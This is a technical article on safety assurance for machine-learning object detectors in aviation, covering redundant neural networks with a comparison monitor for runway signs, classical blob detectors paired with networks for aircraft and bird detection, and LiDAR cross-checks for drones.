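DAL C adds objectives that a neural network cannot meet directly, such as tracing detailed requirements and measuring how much of the design the tests cover. *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposes to make up for this with redundancy and extra checks specific to machine learning.

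The redundancy argument relies on a rule in ARP4754, the industry guideline for developing aircraft systems. If a failure condition can occur only when two independent members of a system both go wrong, the developer may assign the members lower development assurance levels (DALs) than the function. For a DAL C function, both members can be DAL D. The reasoning is that the failure would require two separate development processes to each leave an error in place, and both errors to take effect at once.

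ARP4754 distinguishes two kinds of independence. Functional independence means that the members have different functions, so a mistake in one set of requirements does not affect both. Item development independence means that different people build the members in different ways. Two sign detectors can have only item development independence, because they carry out the same function from the same requirements. Any part that both depend on, such as the camera, must meet the development assurance level of the whole function.

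The rule also applies only to failures that require errors in both networks. If the system reports a sign only when both networks detect it, a false detection requires both to be wrong, but an error in either one is enough to miss a sign. The DAL C argument therefore works for false detections, but for missed signs it holds only if losing the function has no more than a minor effect.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) note that the aviation literature gives engineers little guidance on how a system's architecture should affect the safety requirements of its parts.

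### Two networks and a monitor

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) built the DAL C version by adding a second network, Faster R-CNN, to YOLOv2, along with a monitor that compares the two networks' outputs. YOLOv2 is fast because it predicts boxes and classes in a single stage. Faster R-CNN first picks out regions that may contain an object and then classifies them.

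| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | YOLOv2, one stage | Faster R-CNN, two stages |
| Image-processing layers | DarkNet-19, 19 layers | ResNet50, 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people developed the two networks. The requirements also call for different electronic hardware, but the team tested the networks only as models, so the study offers no evidence on the hardware requirement.

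The monitor compares the class and the box from each network. If the classes match and the boxes overlap enough, it passes on the first network's output. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid and blocks it, and the crew have to look for signs themselves. If both networks miss a sign, the monitor can't detect the error because the networks agree.

Dmitriev and colleagues measure overlap by intersection over union and set the minimum at 0.32 to keep the output available more than 95% of the time. The average overlap on the FlightGear test images was 0.66. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.54, which is impossible for values between 0 and 1; its fitted curve has one of about 0.15. According to that curve, a minimum of 0.32 blocks about 2% of pairs, and a minimum of 0.5 would block about 15%.

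A low minimum overlap is reasonable because two correct detections can err in opposite directions. If one network draws its box a quarter of a sign's width too far left and the other a quarter too far right, each box overlaps the real sign by 0.6 and counts as correct, but the two boxes overlap each other by only 0.33. But the same minimum also accepts a pair in which the second box is exact and the first is off by half the sign's width. The monitor would then pass on the first box, and the text-recognition program would receive only half the sign.

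The cross-check does not cover the text on the signs. In the original design, the class only separates red signs from yellow ones, so two networks can both classify a sign as mandatory while the text-recognition program misreads the runway number on it.

### What the tests measured

The second network achieved an average precision of 100% on its test images, but the study does not say how many images there were. It also does not report how often both networks were wrong together, or what share of wrong outputs the monitor blocked. The 95% target concerns how often the system gives any output, so a system could meet it and still pass on every mistake that the networks share.

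Dmitriev and colleagues see the spread of the overlaps as consistent with two dissimilar networks. However, the overlaps measure how differently the networks draw boxes around the same sign, and they could vary just as much if both networks failed on exactly the same images.

A test set of this size could hardly show whether the two networks' errors are independent. If each network missed 1% of the signs in 250 single-sign images, each would miss two or three. With independent errors, the expected number of signs missed by both would be 0.025. If half of each network's misses were shared, the expected number would be 1.25, but the chance of seeing none would still be almost 30%.

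The approval argument nevertheless relies on the two networks being independent. Of the 23 additional DO-178C and related objectives that the study examined for DAL C, it met 14 directly and four by testing the models instead of the final code. The other five, which include tracing the detailed requirements and measuring test coverage, require evidence that a neural network cannot provide, so the study justified them by the redundant design instead.

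### How many signs the system may miss

The 2023 study does not derive a limit on missed signs from the harm they could cause. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) assesses a related system that looks for "no entry" signs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) revises that assessment and turns its safety targets into requirements for the network.

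Pai considers only the warning to the crew, not the automatic braking. The warning can be lost altogether, come when there is no sign, or fail to come when there is one. The assessment treats loss and malfunction of the warning as minor failure conditions because the pilot is still responsible for spotting the signs. It limits each to 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai calculates a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the detector failing to confirm a sign during taxiing.

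The aircraft has little time to confirm a detection. At 30 knots it covers 15.4 metres a second, so it travels about 46 metres during the three seconds that Pai allows for the pilot to react, and another 20 metres while braking. If the camera can first detect the sign at 85 metres, that leaves 19 metres for confirmation, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. At ten images a second, the camera takes 12 images in that time.

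In Pai's design, the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has a probability of 0.1 of a miss, independently of the others, then

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(12 − *i*), for *i* from 7 to 12, ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* images contain the misses. The result is a quarter of the limit, and the design would meet the limit up to a miss probability of 0.124 per image.

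Pai's system has one network. A designer could reduce false warnings by adding a second of the same quality and counting a detection only when both agree. However, if the networks miss signs independently, the probability of a detection falls from 0.9 to 0.81 per image, and the probability of not confirming the sign rises to about 2.9 × 10⁻³, 14 times the limit. To meet the limit, each network would have to detect the sign in about 93.6% of images instead of 87.6%.

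Pai recognises that successive images are not independent, and assumes they are only to set requirements, not to verify them. For example, if low sun hid the sign in all 12 images on one approach in ten, the network would miss it in 10% of images, which meets the requirement. But the system would fail to confirm one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Testers therefore have to count failures over whole approaches as well as in single images.

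Pai also estimates how many images testers need to show that measured performance is close enough to true performance. For one choice of tolerance, they need at least 26,393 independent images, about a hundred times as many as in the first study's test set. Pai calls this a pessimistic figure that other statistical methods might reduce.

### The same pixels and similar data

Both networks in the sign classifier receive images from the same camera, and the team adapted the second network's input to match the first's. Neither network receives details that the camera fails to capture or that disappear when the software shrinks the image. If snow covers half a sign, neither can recover the hidden half. A red advertising panel with white lettering may also mislead both, because it has the features that any network would learn to associate with a mandatory sign.

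Separate training data can prevent some shared errors. If FlightGear draws the edges of signs in an unusual way, the first network may learn to depend on those edges, but the second will not because it was trained on X-Plane images. Dmitriev and colleagues identified a shared dataset as a significant source of common errors, and they stored the two datasets separately so that images could not pass from one to the other.

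However, both datasets have the same written requirements, which specify three airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego), four kinds of weather and four times of day, none of them night. The requirements call for signs photographed from 10 to 16 metres away, but the system has to recognise signs at up to 75 metres. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots needs about 20 metres to stop even if it brakes at once, so it could not stop before reaching a sign first detected at 16 metres. If neither dataset goes beyond these requirements, both networks are untrained for the distances that matter most, and agreement between them is no evidence that they work at those distances.

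Two networks can also share errors that come from their labels. In the first study, the team traced some apparent failures to imprecise bounding boxes from its own image generator. If two generators both placed the box too low because they measured a sign's height from the wrong point, both networks would learn the same shift, and the monitor would measure a high overlap despite the error. The same could happen with wrong sign positions if both simulators took their airport layouts from one database.

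Pre-training is a less visible link. Developers often start from a network already trained on a large public collection of photographs, then adapt it to their own task with a much smaller set of images. DarkNet-19 and ResNet50 are both available pre-trained on the same collection, ImageNet. If two teams start from these versions, their networks share most of their training images, even if the teams have no pictures of airport signs in common.

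### Comparison with ensembles

Machine-learning engineers have long combined networks in ensembles. They usually train several copies of one design on the same data, starting from different random weights, and average the outputs or take a vote. This tends to improve accuracy because it cancels some of the errors caused by chance in training. Strong disagreement between the copies can also be a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

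The same inputs are difficult for every copy, so the copies' errors are not independent, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The sign classifier is closer to Littlewood and Miller's model of two development methods. How much the dissimilarity helps depends on how much the two networks' difficult inputs differ, which cannot be determined from a list of design differences.

A developer could measure the benefit of using a different design and dataset by training a second copy of YOLOv2 on the original data and running all three networks on the same labelled images. If YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN shared far fewer errors than the two copies of YOLOv2, the benefit would justify the extra work. If both pairs shared a similar number of errors, an ordinary ensemble would protect the aircraft about as well. The test images would have to come from real airports, since images from either simulator would favour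 any network trained on that simulator's images.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite the sign classifier as a demonstration that machine learning can fit conventional development rules up to DAL C. Above that level, they consider standard verification methods insufficient. Their own design, for collision avoidance, pairs a neural network with a second source with no learned component. A very large table already lists the correct manoeuvre for every combination of positions and speeds on a grid, and the network replaces most of it to save memory. The developers compare the network's output with every entry in the table and store the entries it gets wrong, at most 3% in their best configurations. In flight, the computer checks the stored entries first and uses the network only if none matches, so the output is correct at every point on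 the grid.

This works because the correct answers are known in advance and a computer can check them all. A sign detector has no table of correct answers, and there are too many possible inputs to check: the number of possible 128 × 128 colour images has more than 118,000 digits.

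## A classical blob detector beside a neural network

Two neural networks trained on similar images and labels can make the same errors. An algorithm that is not trained on images cannot learn those errors. The usual choice is blob detection, a classical image-processing method that finds compact regions brighter or darker than their surroundings. A distant aircraft or bird can appear as such a region, but so can a scrap of cloud or an insect near the lens. A blob detector can show that something is there but is poor at identifying it.

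### How blob detection works

A blob detector first smooths the image by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve (a Gaussian), and the curve's standard deviation σ, in pixels, is the smoothing scale. Smoothing removes noise and any detail much smaller than σ.

The detector then computes the Laplacian, which adds the second derivatives of brightness in the horizontal and vertical directions. The result is close to zero on plain sky or a steady gradient, strongly positive at the centre of a dark spot and strongly negative at the centre of a bright one. In practice, one filter called the Laplacian of Gaussian does both steps. At a distance *d* from its centre, its weight is proportional to

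(*d*² − 2σ²) × e^(−*d*²/2σ²)

The weights are negative inside a circle of radius √2 × σ and positive outside it. Maji (2025) explains in *Blob detection* that a round blob produces the strongest response when its edge lies on this circle. The response is weaker if the blob is smaller, because some of its surroundings fall inside the circle, or if it is larger, because part of the blob falls outside.

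Second derivatives also shrink as smoothing increases, so the detector multiplies the response by σ² (scale normalisation). Without this factor, a disc's peak response would fall with the square of its radius, and no single threshold would suit both small and large discs. For a uniform disc of radius *r* that differs from its surroundings by a contrast *c*, the size of the normalised response at the centre is

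*c* × (*r*²/σ²) × e^(−*r*²/2σ²)

The response to a disc of radius *r* is largest when the smoothing scale σ is *r*/√2, or about 4.2 pixels for a radius of 6 pixels.

| Smoothing scale σ (pixels) | Response of a 6-pixel disc, as a share of its contrast |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| 4.2 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.42 |
| 12 | 0.22 |

The blob's radius is not known in advance, so the detector applies the filter at many scales. *Blob features* (Haavardsholm, 2023) describes finding peaks by comparing each pixel's response with those of 26 neighbours: eight at the same scale and nine at each of the two adjacent scales. If the blob has a sharp edge, its radius is √2 times the scale of the peak. An aircraft blurred by haze may look more like a soft blob with a Gaussian profile. The filter responds most strongly to such a blob when the filter's scale equals the blob's standard deviation,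 according to *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* (2023).

A threshold then removes weak peaks. A disc 20 grey levels darker than the sky has a peak response of about 15, so a threshold of 10 keeps it but removes a disc that is only 13 levels darker. Lowering the threshold recovers the fainter disc but lets through more noise, as with a neural network's confidence threshold.

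Some blob detectors apply thresholds directly to brightness instead of using the Laplacian. The one described in OpenCV's *cv::SimpleBlobDetector Class Reference* converts the image to black and white at several brightness thresholds, groups touching pixels into regions, and merges regions from different thresholds if their centres are close together. It can then filter the blobs by area or by shape measures such as circularity, 4π × area ÷ perimeter², which is 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square and 0.26 for a strip ten times as long as it is wide. Removing blobs with low circularity gets rid of the edges of clouds, but it would also remove the arm of a crane.

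Motion also helps filter out false detections. If a blob stays in the same place in the image while the aircraft turns, it is probably dirt on the lens.

### Distant aircraft against the sky

An aircraft first appears to a camera as roughly one to ten pixels, slightly darker than the sky. Engineers often look for it with morphological filters, which replace each pixel with the brightest or darkest value in a small window around it. The bottom-hat filter takes the brightest value (dilation), then the darkest value of the result (erosion), and then subtracts the original image.

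Suppose a row of sky pixels all have brightness 200 except for one at 170, and the window is three pixels wide. Dilation erases the dark pixel, and erosion then changes nothing because every pixel is 200. Subtracting the original row leaves 30 where the dark pixel was and zero elsewhere. If a cloud darkens six neighbouring pixels instead, dilation narrows the dark stretch to four and erosion widens it back to six, so the subtraction leaves zero everywhere. The filter keeps dark details narrower than the window and removes everything else, including a white aircraft in sunlight against a dark cloud.

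Small wisps of cloud still get through. To reject them, James, Ford and Molloy (2019) used a hidden Markov model in *A Novel Technique for Rejecting Non-Aircraft Artefacts*. The model tracks the probability that an aircraft is at each pixel, or nowhere in the image. From one frame to the next, probability can stay at a pixel or move to the pixels beside and above it, and it grows where the bottom-hat output is strong. An aircraft produces output in nearly the same place frame after frame, so its probability builds up, whereas the probability produced by random noise soon fades.

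The simpler version of the system declares an aircraft when the probability at any pixel passes a threshold. The better version also subtracts a penalty for probability in the surrounding pixels. A newly visible aircraft occupies about one pixel, while a cloud feature usually covers several, so the penalty mostly lowers the scores of clouds. In one recording, small cloud features produced a sharp peak with the simpler version and with an older method, but not with the version that includes the penalty.

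The test used 15 near-collision encounters between a ScanEagle drone and a Cessna 172 light aircraft. The mean detection distance was 2,445 metres with the penalty, 2,295 for the simpler version and 2,227 for the older method. At a closing speed of 100 metres a second, the extra 218 metres over the older method would give a drone about two more seconds to react. For comparison, James and colleagues cite a study in which pilots who knew that traffic was near spotted 86% of it, at a median of 2,593 metres.

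None of the three methods raised a false alarm on the 15 encounters, but this is weak evidence of how they would perform on other flights, because James and colleagues set each threshold to the lowest value that gave no false alarms on those same encounters.

### Aircraft against the ground

Below the horizon, fields and buildings are full of small dark details, so most systems look for motion instead. In frame differencing, a form of background subtraction, software aligns successive images so that the ground stays in place, subtracts one from the other, and keeps whatever changed. This method also picks up cars, and it is weakest at detecting aircraft on a collision course, which may hardly move against the background.

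In *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid*, James, Ford and Molloy (2019) replaced frame differencing with a neural network that labels every pixel as aircraft or background. They trained it on 17,064 images from flights in which one aircraft approached another head-on. To suppress false alarms, they counted a detection only if the network found an aircraft in nearly the same place in many successive frames.

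| Test recordings | Encounters | Successive frames required | Mean detection distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on approach | 10 | 31 | 1,560 m |
| Almost no motion against the ground | 2 | 15 | 1,972 m |
| Cars also in view | 4 | 19 | 1,923 m |

The system detected the target aircraft in all 16 encounters and ignored all the cars. However, an earlier system with frame differencing had detected head-on aircraft at a mean of 1,890 metres, 330 metres farther away, with no false alarms. The groups in the table used different settings, each chosen to give no false alarms. On the head-on recordings, requiring 16 frames instead of 31 produced 48 false alarms an hour, so the good result for "stationary" aircraft may depend on a setting that would cause too many false alarms in other encounters.

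In another recording, a second aircraft crossed the view, and the network recognised it too intermittently to count as a detection. James and colleagues suspect this was because the training data contained only head-on encounters. A crossing aircraft moves clearly against the ground, so frame differencing would have been more likely to detect it. If this pattern held generally, the network and the classical method would tend to fail on different inputs, which is the favourable case in Littlewood and Miller's model, but one missed aircraft is not enough to establish the pattern.

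The same researchers had already combined the two approaches for aircraft above the horizon. *Learning to Detect Aircraft for Long-Range Vision-Based Sense-and-Avoid Systems* (James, Ford and Molloy, 2018) fused features learned by a neural network with hand-designed ones, which increased the mean detection distance by 299 metres, to 2,527 metres, with no additional false alarms. Such fusion improves a detector but is not a cross-check, because it merges the evidence before there are two detections to compare.

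Early trained detectors showed less of an advantage. The one in *Learning to Detect Aircraft at Low Resolutions* found about 80% of aircraft frame by frame, with about as many false detections as morphological methods. Since 2019, detectors have relied more on trained networks. *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) still aligns successive images to remove the camera's own motion, but then passes them to two trained classifiers in sequence. Newer designs also use some classical methods. *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* (2025) describes the winning entry in an earlier contest to tell drones from birds, which added template matching (comparing parts of the image with stored examples) to its neural detector.

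### BirdRecorder's comparison

BirdRecorder is a ground-based system that stops or slows a wind turbine when a red kite, a protected bird of prey, flies too close. Like an air-traffic detector, it has to find an object a few pixels wide in a large sky and identify it in time to act. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (Klar, Gifary and colleagues, 2025) compares a blob detector and neural networks on this task.

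Eight fixed cameras cover the whole sky and take four images a second. A detector marks regions that may contain a bird, and a second neural network classifies each region as a kite, another bird, an aircraft or something else. Software then tracks the object between frames, and movable cameras with long lenses measure its distance.

The first versions of the system found birds by frame differencing and blob detection. Treetops and turbine blades move too, so the team masked those areas, but the system then repeatedly lost track of birds there. The method also had about ten settings that needed laborious retuning for different weather. The team later replaced it with SSD300, a neural detector that takes images 300 pixels square. Each camera image measures 5,328 × 4,608 pixels, so software first cuts it into overlapping tiles.

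In the comparison, the tuned blob detector had a recall of 59.3% but also reported many patches of image noise as objects. SSD300 reached 62.4% with far fewer false detections. Klar and colleagues plot YOLOv9, a newer network, on the same precision-recall graph but give no separate figure for it. The networks' clear advantage is in false detections. SSD300's recall is only three percentage points higher than the blob detector's, and 62.4% is its highest recall at any confidence threshold. At a threshold strict enough for practical use, it might find fewer birds than the blob detector.

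Both recall figures come from the project's test data, which cover different seasons, weather and sun angles, but the study does not state how many birds or full images the detection test included. The team used frame differencing to extract 23.9 million small crops from 18.8 million images recorded between 2019 and 2021, and ornithologists labelled 680,000 of the crops. The collection therefore excludes any bird that frame differencing never detected. If the detection test relied on these labels, both recalls may be too high. A network trained on them would also depend on the classical method's selection, so the two methods would be less independent than they appear.

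Klar and colleagues tested the classifier separately on more than 100,000 labelled crops, divided equally among its four classes. It was 98.2% accurate. It classified a non-bird as a bird in 1.1% of the crops and a bird as a non-bird in 0.7%. Since half the crops showed birds, it accepted about 2.2% of the non-birds and rejected about 1.4% of the birds. These two kinds of error account for the entire 1.8% error rate, so the accuracy figure may not count kites mistaken for other birds as errors. None of these figures include birds that the detector missed, because the classifier never received them.

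A field test in autumn 2022 used the older version of BirdRecorder, with blob detection. Ornithologists followed red kites with laser rangefinders, and the system detected 85% of the flight tracks within 350 metres and 50% of those between 351 and 700 metres. Klar and colleagues attribute the lower figure largely to the difficulty of measuring long distances with a pair of cameras. These percentages are not comparable with the recall of 59.3% because they count whole tracks, and the system may detect a bird in one image after missing it in the previous one.

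### Veto, trigger or alert

If a system accepts SSD300's detections only when the blob detector confirms them, the combined recall cannot exceed the blob detector's 59.3%, even with a perfect network. If the two detectors miss birds independently, the combined recall is 0.593 × 0.624 = 37%. If they tend to miss different birds, it could be as low as 22%. The study does not report how many birds both detectors found, so the true figure could be anywhere between 22% and 59%.

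If the blob detector must confirm every detection the network makes, it acts as a veto. It could instead trigger closer inspection or raise an alert when the network detects nothing. The table applies BirdRecorder's recall figures to each role.

| Role | How the system uses blobs | Combined recall | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Rejects network detections without a matching blob | 22–59% | Only those that both detectors report |
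| Trigger | Runs a network only on regions around blobs | 59% at most | Only blobs that the network accepts |
| Alert | Also reacts to blobs that the network does not report | 62–100% | Those of either detector |

Letting a blob detector veto a network's detections makes sense if an unnecessary reaction is more dangerous than a missed object. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) suggests pairing different sensing and detection functions to recognise a network's false detections. But a blob detector can veto only false detections that do not look like blobs. In *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025), a network's false detections clustered around reflections, irregular textures and fine background detail, and most were small. *Improving Small Drone Detection* cites another study in which insects and clouds caused most of the false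 detections from camera images. A blob detector would probably confirm many of these false detections.

The YOLO-FEDER study instead used a size filter to reduce false detections. Measured performance improved, but the test also left out the small real drones, so the improvement does not show how many distant drones the filter would screen out.

As a trigger, the blob detector mainly saves computing power. Covering one BirdRecorder image takes at least 288 tiles of 300 by 300 pixels, so eight cameras at four images a second produce more than 9,200 tiles a second. Processing them would keep almost three of the system's four graphics processors busy at their peak speed, even if the tiles did not overlap. A small drone cannot carry such a computer. If the blob detector marked 20 regions per image, the network would process 20 tiles instead of 288.

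The designer can also set a trigger's threshold low to raise its recall, because a false blob only leads to a closer look. BirdRecorder's classifier would accept about 22 out of 1,000 false blobs if they resembled the non-birds in its test set. The remaining errors can add up quickly. *A cascaded method to detect aircraft in video imagery* (Dey, 2011) reports that an early detector that worked in successive stages had a 98% tracking rate out to five miles, with one false detection every 50 frames. At ten frames a second, that would be 720 false detections an hour.

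A trigger has the same blind spots as a veto, because the network never examines a region without a blob. A designer could reduce this weakness by also running the network over the whole image once every few seconds.

The alert role is the only one in which the blob detector can catch objects the network misses, such as a weather balloon when the training images contained only aircraft. If their misses were independent, BirdRecorder's two detectors together would find 85% of birds instead of 62%. Because the blob detector also produces many false detections, an alert needs strict filters for size, motion and persistence, and a mild response, such as slowing down or pointing a second camera at the blob.

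BirdRecorder's developers replaced blob detection instead of keeping it beside SSD300, so their results do not directly measure any of the three roles.

### What the two detectors still share

A classical blob detector isn't trained, so it shares no training images, labels or pre-training with a network and learns no shortcuts. A network trained only on head-on images of aircraft might fail to detect one seen from the side, whereas a blob detector responds only to size, shape and contrast. Ordinary software assurance also suits a blob detector, because an engineer can trace each step to a requirement and use the formulas above to calculate the correct response to a test image.

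People still choose a blob detector's settings, usually by testing them on recordings. If those recordings were also used to train the network, both detectors may perform poorly in weather the recordings don't include.

Both detectors also depend on the same lens and exposure. An ordinary camera image records brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. If a long exposure pushes both the sky and a pale aircraft to 255, the contrast between them is zero and neither detector can find the aircraft. Glare can hide an aircraft in the same way.

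Resolution also limits both detectors. Lai, Ford and colleagues (2012), in *Field-of-View, Detection Range, and False Alarm Trade-Offs in Vision-Based Aircraft Detection*, found in flight tests that a narrower field of view increases detection distance. If a camera spreads 1,280 pixels over 40 degrees, an aircraft with a ten-metre wingspan covers about nine pixels at two kilometres. Narrowing the view to 20 degrees doubles this to 18 pixels, which helps both detectors, but neither can find an aircraft in the half of the original view that the camera no longer covers.

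## LiDAR as a second sensor for detecting drones and obstacles

A neural network and a blob detector that use the same camera are both affected by its glare, exposure and resolution. LiDAR supplies its own light and measures distance directly, so it can reveal some errors that both camera-based detectors make. However, its range is much shorter than a camera's, and some weather affects both sensors.

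### Laser ranging and point clouds

A LiDAR unit emits a short laser pulse and times the echo. The light covers the distance twice at the speed of light, *c*, so

distance = *c* × time ÷ 2

An echo from 100 metres away takes about 0.67 microseconds to return, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. The unit also records the direction of each pulse, so each echo has a position in three dimensions. These positions form a point cloud.

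LiDAR beams spread apart as they travel, so a distant object returns few points. Suppose a unit's beams are 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and 0.2 degrees apart vertically, and the target is a drone 1 metre wide and 0.3 metres high.

| Distance | Gap between beams, horizontal × vertical | Average points per scan | Scans in which a row of beams crosses the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 9 × 17 cm | 20 | 100% |
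| 100 m | 17 × 35 cm | 5 | 86% |
| 200 m | 35 × 70 cm | 1 | 43% |

The average number of LiDAR points returned from a drone falls with the square of the distance. At 200 metres, every row of beams passes above or below the drone in more than half the scans. In the other scans, one row crosses it and returns about three points.

### Finding objects in a point cloud

The simplest way to find objects is geometric clustering, which needs no training. Software groups LiDAR points that lie close together, then keeps the groups whose size matches the objects of interest. DBSCAN, a common clustering method, forms a group only where enough points lie within a set radius and discards isolated points as noise.

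The minimum number of LiDAR points required for a detection is hard to set for small drones. Khosravi, Ventura and Basiri (2026), in *Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity*, flew a quadrotor carrying a LiDAR unit near another quadrotor that was 45 centimetres across. At 10 to 25 metres, the target typically returned only one or two points per scan. The target was in view in 628 scans. When the software required at least four points, it found the target in 28 of those scans and made no false detections. When it accepted single points but required them to persist over several scans, it found the target in 189 scans and made 58 false detections.

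The best of Khosravi and colleagues' eight settings produced 318 correct detections and 36 false ones, a precision of about 90%. They report a recall of 80% for this setting, but their table lists 310 missed detections, which gives a recall of 51%.

*On Onboard LiDAR-based Flying Object Detection* (Vrba, Walter and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that combines many scans into a map. The map divides the space around the drone into small cubes and records which contain echoes and which the beams have passed through. The detector uses the surrounding cubes to classify each group of points as background, a flying object or unknown. A group surrounded by free space can be a flying object, whereas one attached to a wall is background. In tests, the detector found a small drone 20 metres away with almost 100% recall and located it to within about 0.2 metres.

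Software can also use motion to remove false detections. *MODISSA* (2021) describes a ground vehicle that searches LiDAR scans for isolated objects of suspicious size, tracks them, and discards any that do not move. This filter suits a vehicle guarding against approaching drones, but not an aircraft in flight, because a hovering drone or a crane may be in its path.

The alternative to clustering is a neural network trained on labelled point clouds. It can learn an object's shape as well as its size, but only if the object returns enough points to show its shape. Khosravi and colleagues note that most such networks come from research on cars, where a target returns dozens or hundreds of points.

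### Comparing a camera detection with LiDAR points

To compare LiDAR data with a camera image, software has to work out where each LiDAR point would appear in the image. This requires calibration, in which engineers measure the position and angle of one sensor relative to the other. They can place a board in view of both sensors and adjust the estimated position and angle until the LiDAR points from the board line up with the board in the image.

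After converting a point to the camera's coordinates, the software projects it into the image. If the point is *X* metres to the right of the camera's axis, *Y* metres below it and *Z* metres ahead, its pixel position is

*u* = *u*₀ + *f* × *X*/*Z*

*v* = *v*₀ + *f* × *Y*/*Z*

The centre of the image is (*u*₀, *v*₀), and *f* is the focal length in pixels. For a camera whose image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 40 degrees, *f* is about 1,758. A point 2 metres to the right and 100 metres ahead therefore appears about 35 pixels to the right of the centre.

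An error of half a degree in the calibrated angle shifts every point by about 15 pixels at any distance. A drone 1 metre wide covers only 18 pixels at 100 metres, so the points would barely overlap it. An error of 5 centimetres in the sensors' relative position shifts points by 9 pixels at 10 metres but by less than one pixel at 100 metres, so it matters mainly at close range.

The two measurements also have to come from the same moment. If the sensors' clocks differ by 100 milliseconds, an aircraft moving at 50 metres a second travels 5 metres in between. If it is crossing the view 100 metres away, the LiDAR points will be 88 pixels from its position in the image. Rotation causes similar errors. If the drone carrying the sensors turns at 30 degrees a second, the same delay shifts everything in the image by about 90 pixels, including objects that are standing still.

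The association gate has to allow for all these errors, so software can enlarge the camera's bounding box by a margin and look for a group of LiDAR points inside it. Grouping the points first matters because a box around a drone in front of a building also contains points from the wall behind it. A single camera gives direction but not distance, so the gate is a pyramid that widens with distance, and any object inside it could match.

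Size helps rule out wrong matches. For small angles, an object's width is its distance multiplied by its angular width in radians. If the camera's box is 0.5 degrees wide and the LiDAR points are 100 metres away, the object is 0.87 metres wide, which is plausible for a drone. If the points are 5 metres away, the object is 4 centimetres wide and is more likely to be an insect. A system designed to accept drones between 0.3 and 2 metres wide would accept this box only if the LiDAR distance is between 34 and 229 metres.

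A lack of LiDAR points from the direction of the box is harder to interpret. A box 0.5 degrees square covers about 12 beams of the unit in the example, so a solid object within range should return several points. If there are none, the camera's detection may be false, for example because of a droplet on its lens, or the object may be too far away or reflect too little laser light. A cross-check that always treats missing points as disagreement would reject every camera detection of an aircraft beyond the LiDAR unit's range.

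A designer can save computing power by having one sensor direct the other, but this makes their agreement less informative. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) describes a ground system in which a radar points a camera at suspected drones. In the original training images, 70% of the objects were in a narrow area at the centre. A network trained on these images could learn to associate drones with the centre, where the radar would normally put any suspected object. Belcaid and colleagues therefore moved the drones to random positions in the training images and had the network search the whole image.

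*CAMF-Det* (2026) fuses camera and LiDAR data inside one detector to find vehicles and other objects on the ground from a drone. Fusing the sensors this way removes the cross-check between them.

### A LiDAR detector trained on simulated drones

In *Real-Time Sense and Detect of Drones Using Deep Learning and Airborne LiDAR* (2023), Manduhu, Dow and colleagues present what they call the first airborne LiDAR system to detect drones with a three-dimensional deep-learning model. One drone carries the system to monitor others that are inspecting a bridge or a harbour lock. If two drones get too close, the system alerts the pilot on the ground.

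The system uses PointPillars, an existing network developed for cars. PointPillars divides the horizontal plane into a grid and groups the points above and below each cell into a vertical pillar. A small network turns each pillar into a set of numbers, which the software arranges as a flat image. A convolutional network, the type commonly used for camera images, then searches this image for objects and predicts a three-dimensional box around each one.

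Because drones, unlike cars, are at widely different heights, Manduhu and colleagues divided the space into layers one metre high, typically ten above the sensor and ten below, and trained the network to treat drones in different layers as separate classes. They also changed the calculations to skip empty parts of the grid, which made the network 2.3 times as fast.

Recording close encounters between real drones is slow and risky, so the team used a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the LiDAR unit and its surroundings. They started with 400 real frames, each covering 100 milliseconds, and removed the drone from them to leave only the background. They then placed a computer model of the drone at random positions and angles and traced simulated laser beams onto it. This produced 2,495 simulated drones with at least ten points each, which they inserted into the backgrounds.

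For the test, they recorded 2,694 new frames at the same site, a railway bridge in Ireland. Drones were present in 1,555 of them.

| Training data | Echo strength used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,603 real frames | Yes | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 2,495 simulated drones | No | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 2,495 simulated drones and 400 real frames | No | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 2,495 rotated and moved copies of real drones, and 400 real frames | No | 0.77 | 0.51 |

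The best result, according to the paper's summary, was over 80% recall and 96% precision. Training on simulated drones worked better than training on real drones copied to new positions, probably because a copied drone keeps a pattern of points that the scanner would never produce at the new position. The comparison with real data is less clear, because the network trained on real frames also used the strength of each echo. When the team added echo strength to the best training set, precision fell from 96% to 52%, which suggests that the simulated strengths were unrealistic.

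If each of the 1,555 frames contained one drone, the best network missed about 311 drones and made about 52 false detections in four and a half minutes of data, or almost 700 false detections an hour. Some of these may be real drones that the network placed slightly wrong, because a detection counted as correct only if its box overlapped the true box by at least 30% in three dimensions. The network's boxes are 1.6 metres long and wide and 1 metre high. Shifting a box by half a metre along each axis moves it less than 0.9 metres but reduces the overlap to 13%, so the test would count one false detection and one missed drone.

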